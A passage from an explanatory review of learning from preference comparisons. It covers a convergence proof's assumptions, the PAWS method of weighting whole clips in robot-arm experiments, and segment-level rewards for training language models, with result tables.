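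The paper also proves that the learned policy comes close to the best possible return on the true task. The theorem applies to tasks with a finite number of states and assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also assumes that the labels agree with the true returns, that the reward model can represent the same ranking, and that the learned returns are close to the true ones on most trajectories.

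The proof relies mainly on this last assumption, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. If three trajectories have true returns of 1, 2 and 3, learned returns of 10, 20 and 30 put them in the same order. The proof also applies the assumption to trajectories from the final policy, which may be quite different from those compared, and puts any remaining mismatch into an error term of unspecified size.

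A second scoring rule adds up how valuable each automaton transition was to a "teacher" agent trained in a simpler environment. To test the rule, Alinejad and colleagues scored 200 unfinished Dungeon Quest trajectories and let an agent continue 50 times from the end of each. The agent completed the task in 94% of continuations from the higher-scoring half and 73% from the lower-scoring half.

A designer has to write or learn the automaton, which is difficult for large tasks. In RLAF the automaton both compares trajectories and tracks subgoals, but people could make the comparisons while the automaton tracks the subgoals, as long as they can see the events it records.

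### Updating the policy with whole clips

A memory doesn't help with the other part of the problem, which is that the labels leave the rewards of single steps undetermined. According to the diagnosis in *PAWS*, policies suffer because they learn from estimates for single steps, which no label has tested. SP3O avoids this by having no reward model. PAWS keeps a learned model but uses it only on clips:

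1. It trains a network to estimate the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each step, so that the sums over clips explain the labels. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with advantages in place of rewards.
2. It adds up the estimates for each recorded clip $\tau$ and gives the clip a weight:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

3. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, counting every action in a clip by the clip's weight. The policy $\pi$ maximises

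$$\sum_\tau w(\tau) \sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The exponential comes from looking for the mix of clips with the highest average advantage that stays within a set distance of the recorded data. The number $\lambda$ controls how selective the method is. To set it, PAWS calculates the effective sample size, which measures how many clips really influence the policy:

$$\frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_K^2}$$

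Here $w_1$ to $w_K$ are the weights of the $K$ recorded clips.

For four clips with total advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the best clip 64% of the total weight and an effective sample size of 2.1. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives it 87% and an effective size of 1.3, while a $\lambda$ of 4 gives it 35% and an effective size of 3.7. The designer chooses the effective size as a share of the dataset, and the algorithm finds the matching $\lambda$. In tests on three tasks, a share of 10% worked best with 500 labels, but a much larger share worked better with 50.

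Suppose a four-step clip has a total advantage of 2. With $\lambda = 1$, PAWS gives each action in the clip a weight of 7.4, whether the network assigns 0.5 to every step or 2 to the first step and 0 to the others. A method that weights single steps would treat these cases differently, although the label can't distinguish them.

The same rule makes the policy imitate the mistakes in a good clip as strongly as everything else in it. *PAWS* acknowledges this but argues that quality is usually consistent within a clip, for example when operators of different skill control a robot remotely. The researchers built this consistency into their data by recording four versions of a policy, from poor to expert. They concede that weights for single steps would probably work better if good and bad actions were mixed at random.

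### Tests of PAWS

The main experiments used ten simulated robot-arm tasks and 64-step clips. A script labeled the clips using the action probabilities of the best policy, which correspond to advantages, so the labels suited the advantage model. The table shows each task's average success rate over ten runs.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all clips equally | 46.2% | 57.3% |
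| CPL, which trains the policy directly on comparisons | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| IQL with learned step advantages | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, per-step network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |

PAWS had a clear lead with 500 labels but only a very small one with 50. The per-step network did as well as the transformer, so access to the rest of the clip made no visible difference here.

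On each of four running and walking tasks, one of the two PAWS versions had the highest average return with either number of labels, but it was not always the same version. On HalfCheetah with 50 labels, the per-step version scored 810, less than the 1,019 from imitating all clips equally.

A more direct test of the diagnosis kept the learned advantages and changed only how the policy used them.

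| Labels | Network | Weights for single steps | Weights for whole clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Per-step | 40% | 51% |
| 50 | Transformer | 44% | 52% |
| 500 | Per-step | 67% | 78% |
| 500 | Transformer | 63% | 78% |

Whole-clip weights helped in every row. The benefit in percentage points was no larger with 50 labels than with 500, although *PAWS* describes it as particularly large when labels are few.

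In another experiment, the researchers trained the transformer on 64-step clips and then cut them into shorter pieces for the policy update. The success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8, which is hardly better than with single steps.

These results fit the diagnosis, but averaging could also explain them. Suppose every step in a good clip is better than every step in a bad one by 0.1, and each estimate has an independent error of about 1. Over 8 steps, the difference adds up to 0.8, while the errors partly cancel and add up to about 2.8. Over 64 steps, the difference is 6.4 and the error is about 8. Longer clips would then help simply because each came from one policy of steady quality. Repeating the experiment on clips of mixed quality would help separate the explanations.

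The researchers also varied the clip length for both labels and updates. Policies trained with single-step weights became much worse as clips grew from 1 to about 16 steps, while PAWS stayed fairly stable. They kept the total number of labeled steps roughly constant, using 10,000 comparisons of 64-step clips and 20,000 of 32-step clips. At that rate, single-step clips would need 640,000 comparisons, so the good result for very short clips is of little use to anyone who relies on human labelers.

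Ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips on two tasks, and the researchers trained one policy per person and method. At opening a door, PAWS succeeded in 86% of attempts with the per-step network and 82% with the transformer, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer. At pressing a button, the figures were 56%, 57% and 55%, differences well within the margin of error.

PAWS avoids credit assignment more than it solves it. The researchers ranked the steps in each clip twice, once by how likely the expert was to take the recorded action and once by how likely the learned policy was to take it. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.22 for PAWS and 0.05 with single-step weights, where 1 is perfect agreement.

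PAWS also does not give the policy a memory. Suppose the guide robot should point the same way twice, and its training data contain as many good clips of it pointing left twice as pointing right twice. The transformer version can give these clips high weights and give low weights to clips that mix left and right. But the policy's input is the same resting posture before each gesture, so it learns to point left half the time and right half the time. As a result, half of its pairs of gestures will still be inconsistent.

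### Rewards for stretches of text

Language models have the same problem when people compare complete responses but training needs feedback on parts of them. A reward for the whole response comes late and doesn't identify the good parts, while a reward for every token can be hard to interpret because a token may be only a fragment of a word. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead reward short segments, roughly phrases of up to about twenty tokens.

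The method starts a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict, meaning that the original language model's entropy is above a threshold (1.75 in the main experiments). After "the Sierra Nevada mountain", the word "range" is nearly certain, so it stays in the same segment. The reward model scores every segment and is trained so that the average score predicts which response people preferred.

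When training the language model, however, Yin and colleagues maximise the sum of the segment rewards. A longer response could then earn more just by having more segments with positive rewards. Typical rewards also vary with position, so they adjust each reward by the mean and standard deviation for its relative position $p$, which runs from just above 0 to 1 at the end:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{sd}(p)}$$

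They estimate the mean and standard deviation as linear functions of $\ln p$. If a segment halfway through scores 0.8, where the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, its new reward is 1.5. The algorithm divides this equally among the segment's tokens. An average segment now gets a reward of 0, which removes the incentive to add more average segments.

The adjustment raised the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, to 31%, from 20% with no adjustment. Using the same mean and standard deviation at every position gave 17%. Responses were also about 7% shorter with the adjustment than with either alternative.

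Yin and colleagues also compared units of different sizes on Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark of the same kind.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
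| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Segment, scored by the whole-response model | 14.4% | 11.1% |

The last row is the closest parallel to the problem that PAWS addresses. A reward model trained only on complete responses scored parts of responses so inaccurately that training with it made the language model worse. The language model's average AlpacaEval response shrank from 1,473 characters to 691.

Segment rewards also scored highest with two other language models, but the order of the other units changed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, token rewards had a win rate of 26% on Arena-Hard, compared with 19% for whole-response rewards. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because segments also differ from sentences and tokens in where the cuts fall.
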